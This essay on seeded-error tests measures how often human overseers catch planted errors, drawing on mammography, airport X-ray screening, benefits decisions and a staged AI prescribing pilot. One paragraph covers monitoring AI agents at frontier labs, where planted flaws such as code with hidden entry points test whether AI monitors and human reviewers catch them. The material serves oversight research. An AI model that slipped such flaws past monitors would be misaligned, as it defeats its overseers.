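A *seeded-error test* avoids this problem by placing known wrong outputs among real ones and counting how many the operator catches. One test in radiology is a good model, although it measured how doctors read scans and not how they respond to AI. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, hid 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, among the scans that 14 radiologists were reading for a hospital's breast-screening service.

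The organisation must first choose realistic errors for which it is certain of the right answer. In the hospital, biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the healthy patients had shown no sign of cancer for at least two years after their scans. The researchers picked cancers of different types and difficulty, including some that radiologists had originally missed. The benefits agency could copy files from appeals that claimants won. Nobody appeals against a payment that continues, so the agency would also need cases like the forged lease, where the software wrongly recommends paying.

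Next, it has to hide the test cases. Evans and colleagues gave them invented names, birth dates and record numbers, and added them slowly over nine months. The share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case.

The slow pace mattered because people miss more of what they rarely see. Nine months after the hidden test ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, knowing that they were in a study. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers, compared with 30 per cent in the hidden test. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at work. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, which may explain part of the gap, but *The message matters* cites a series of laboratory studies in which people also missed more targets when targets were rare. An open exam would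 therefore probably make benefits officers look better than they are, and one test file among 210 a day would give a more accurate result.

The test must not harm anyone. The hospital's records system blocked official reports on the test cases, and radiologists learned that a case was a test when they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. The agency should use invented claimants and make sure no decision about them can start or stop a real payment. Planting a false income in a real person's file would be reckless, because an officer might act on it before anyone could intervene. Staff deserve protection too. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and an ethics board had approved the study. The agency can tell its officers that it runs tests without telling them which files it has planted.

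The agency should score false alarms as well as catches, because an officer who rejects everything catches every error. That is why the hospital test included 50 healthy scans. Radiologists wrongly flagged 20 per cent of them at work and 27 per cent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes of such a decision, which for the officer would be these:

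| | She rejects the recommendation | She accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is wrong | Catch | Miss |
| The recommendation is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Suppose she rejects 16 of 20 wrong recommendations (80 per cent) and three of 60 right ones (5 per cent). If she performs like this on real files, her review raises accuracy as long as the software is right less than about 94 per cent of the time.

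But 20 errors are too few to be confident of the 80 per cent figure. The 95 per cent interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty due to chance, runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, so the officer might miss two errors in five or fewer than one in ten. If she caught 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71 to 87 per cent. With one planted error each working day, one officer would take about five months to see 100, while ten officers would take two weeks. Pooling their results would give the agency a fairly precise figure for the office but not for any one officer. Evans and colleagues made the same compromise by treating all 14 radiologists as a single observer. The errors also have to vary, because 100 copies of the renamed-employer fault would test only whether officers catch that fault.

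Finally, the agency must repeat the test after updates. If the provider fixes the fault with renamed employers but the new version misreads part-time contracts, the old test files no longer represent the errors officers will meet. The EDPS recommends reassessing oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training out of date.

### Fields that already plant errors

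Many airports test security screeners during ordinary work with software that adds X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of these images on average. At many airports, EU rules bar screeners whose scores are too low from working until they have retrained and passed an exam.

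The 88 per cent probably overstates the share of real weapons that screeners would catch, because some of the test images were unrealistic, and unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and they judged about a third to be unrealistic. Some of the weapons lay at an odd angle or seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65 per cent of the images of loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8 per cent of the images of bags.

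The scores are more useful for comparing people. Screeners who do better on projected images also do better on a separate certification test. Similarly, a benefits agency could use planted files to test whether officers catch more errors with ten minutes than with two, even if the exact percentages would differ for real claims.

Airports also use the projected images to make screeners more alert, by showing them threats more often and telling them how they did. This is good for safety but complicates the measurement, because a screener who regularly sees fake guns may catch more real ones than she would without the test. An airport that stopped projecting images could not assume its screeners would keep performing as well as they did on their last test.

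A performance test can also become a formality. In 2016 the GAO found that incomplete and unreliable test data limited how well the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could evaluate its screeners. Some airports had not reported their results. According to the GAO, the TSA issued new procedures that October.

Projected images also test only one part of the checkpoint. In September 2015, investigators covertly tested US airport security. An inspector general told a congressional hearing that the tests had revealed failures in technology and procedures as well as human error. A screener can have an excellent score on projected images while a scanner fails to show a real weapon or a colleague waves a passenger through.

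American clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results are already known, though not to the staff, alongside patients' samples. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite laboratories and airports as precedents for testing human reviewers at the companies that develop the most advanced AI. These companies increasingly let AI agents write code and do research, while other AI systems monitor the agents and flag suspicious activity for people to review. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden entry point, and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the people. They found no published test of this kind on the human reviewers, although their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested AI monitors this way.

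Measuring the whole chain is important because reviewers can't catch flaws in records they never see. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. Even if those reviewers recognised every planted flaw they saw, the company would still have to rely on its automatic filters to pick the right 50.

### Finding out why a test failed

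A seeded-error test can show that officers miss 40 per cent of errors, but not why. The framework of Gaube and colleagues can help find the cause. It divides oversight into four repeating steps, in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Monitoring works only if the overseer has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and a suitable action must be available and practical.

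Suppose the officer misses a planted case with a renamed employer. The agency can check whether the file contained the payslip, whether she opened it, and whether she understood that it contradicted the score. If all three are true and she still clicked "approve", the cause may be the form she must fill in after each rejection. The remedy depends on the cause, since a better screen will not help an officer who already knows that the recommendation is wrong.

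The framework also distinguishes three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases, which leads to changes in the system or the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Planted files test the real-time layer. To test the systemic layer, the agency could add a cluster of similar faults to a copy of its data and measure how many weeks its analyst takes to find it.

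Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template can uncover gaps in a plan. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. However, the trials did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors, so the template can complement a performance test but can't replace one.

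An overseer also needs to know what her job is before anyone can fairly test her. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, and they asked for a clear role description. If the agency wants its officers to focus on claims with two similar jobs, it should tell them so and then test them on that task.

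### Who should run the tests?

An agency that tests its own officers has an incentive to plant errors that are easy to catch. Johann Laux's 2023 proposal for building distrust into oversight applies to auditors as well as reviewers, because either group may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. For example, an auditor who depends on the agency for her next contract has a reason not to plant the hardest cases.

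Laux therefore suggests rotating auditors, but he recognises the drawback, since an auditor who has just learned how a fraud score fails may have to hand over to someone who has not. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest further by keeping its own test files and not showing them to agencies in advance. That would work best where many agencies use the same software. For a system that only one town uses, somebody would have to create new files, and the people who know the system's faults best probably work for the town or the provider.

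Adding reviewers does not always improve oversight. Laux argues that two people are almost always too few for their individual errors to cancel out, and that larger groups can amplify mistakes as well as correct them. A seeded-error test can show whether extra reviewers help in a particular workplace. If one employee catches 70 per cent of false face matches and two working in sequence catch 72 per cent, the second check adds very little. If their errors were independent and either could reject a match, the pair would catch 91 per cent.

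### Relying less on individual reviewers

If tests show that officers catch few errors, the agency can improve their working conditions or rely on them less. To rely on them less, it could monitor many cases together, for example by having an analyst compare scores with the results of appeals. But appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest, so the agency should also fully investigate a random sample of claims, including some with low scores, to find problems such as forged leases.

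In medicine, the law professor W. Nicholson Price II goes further. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate AI recommendations one by one. For now, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and support. Later, he wants regulators to test whether medical AI works safely with little oversight by clinicians, including in places with few medical experts. After approval, experts would check random samples of its work.

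This approach is useful even to hospitals that keep their reviewers. If the AI is safe without review, an inattentive doctor does little damage. If it is not safe, the hospital knows that patients depend on the doctor's review and that it must test that review too. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works matters most in the second case.

Random checks can also make better use of doctors' time. Suppose a program makes 10,000 recommendations. A doctor who glances at each for 30 seconds spends 83 hours and may catch very little. Examining a random 200 of them for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours and gives a fair estimate of the error rate. However, this helps patients with wrong recommendations among the other 9,800 only if the results lead someone to fix or stop the program, so random checks are a poor substitute for individual review when a single error can kill.

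Like other evidence of reliability, results from testing the AI alone may not transfer. Price himself cites a program that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital rather than signs of disease. A rural clinic without specialists has the most to gain from AI that needs little oversight, but is also the least able to notice such a failure. Someone else would have to run and pay for the local tests.

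### Utah's staged pilot

A pilot in Utah reduces physician review in stages. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

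The first stage should reveal common and obvious faults before they reach patients. But if physicians accept 98 of 100 prescriptions, this shows only that they agreed with the AI, perhaps partly because they saw its choice first. Even if they judged all 100 cases perfectly and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without a serious error, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

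Reviews after the fact could show how patients respond to the treatment, which approval in advance cannot, provided that someone follows the patients up. These reviews could not stop the first wrong prescription from reaching a patient. The weekly sample can catch a later decline, but how soon depends on the sample's size. If 1 per cent of prescriptions were wrong and physicians checked 20 a week, they would have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing an error in any given week.

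None of the stages would show whether the AI could safely prescribe stronger drugs or treat other conditions. Looser review is easier to defend for a short list of acne treatments than for heart medicine. The numbers 100 and 500 would also mean little if review loosened regardless of what the physicians found.

Utah could have a second physician choose treatments for a random share of the same patients without seeing the AI's choices. This would show how often a physician independently makes the same choice as the AI. Utah could also add invented patients to the physicians' queue, some with a wrong prescription, such as a cream containing an ingredient the patient is allergic to. If physicians missed many of these errors, their approval of the first 100 real prescriptions would be weak evidence that the AI was ready for less review.
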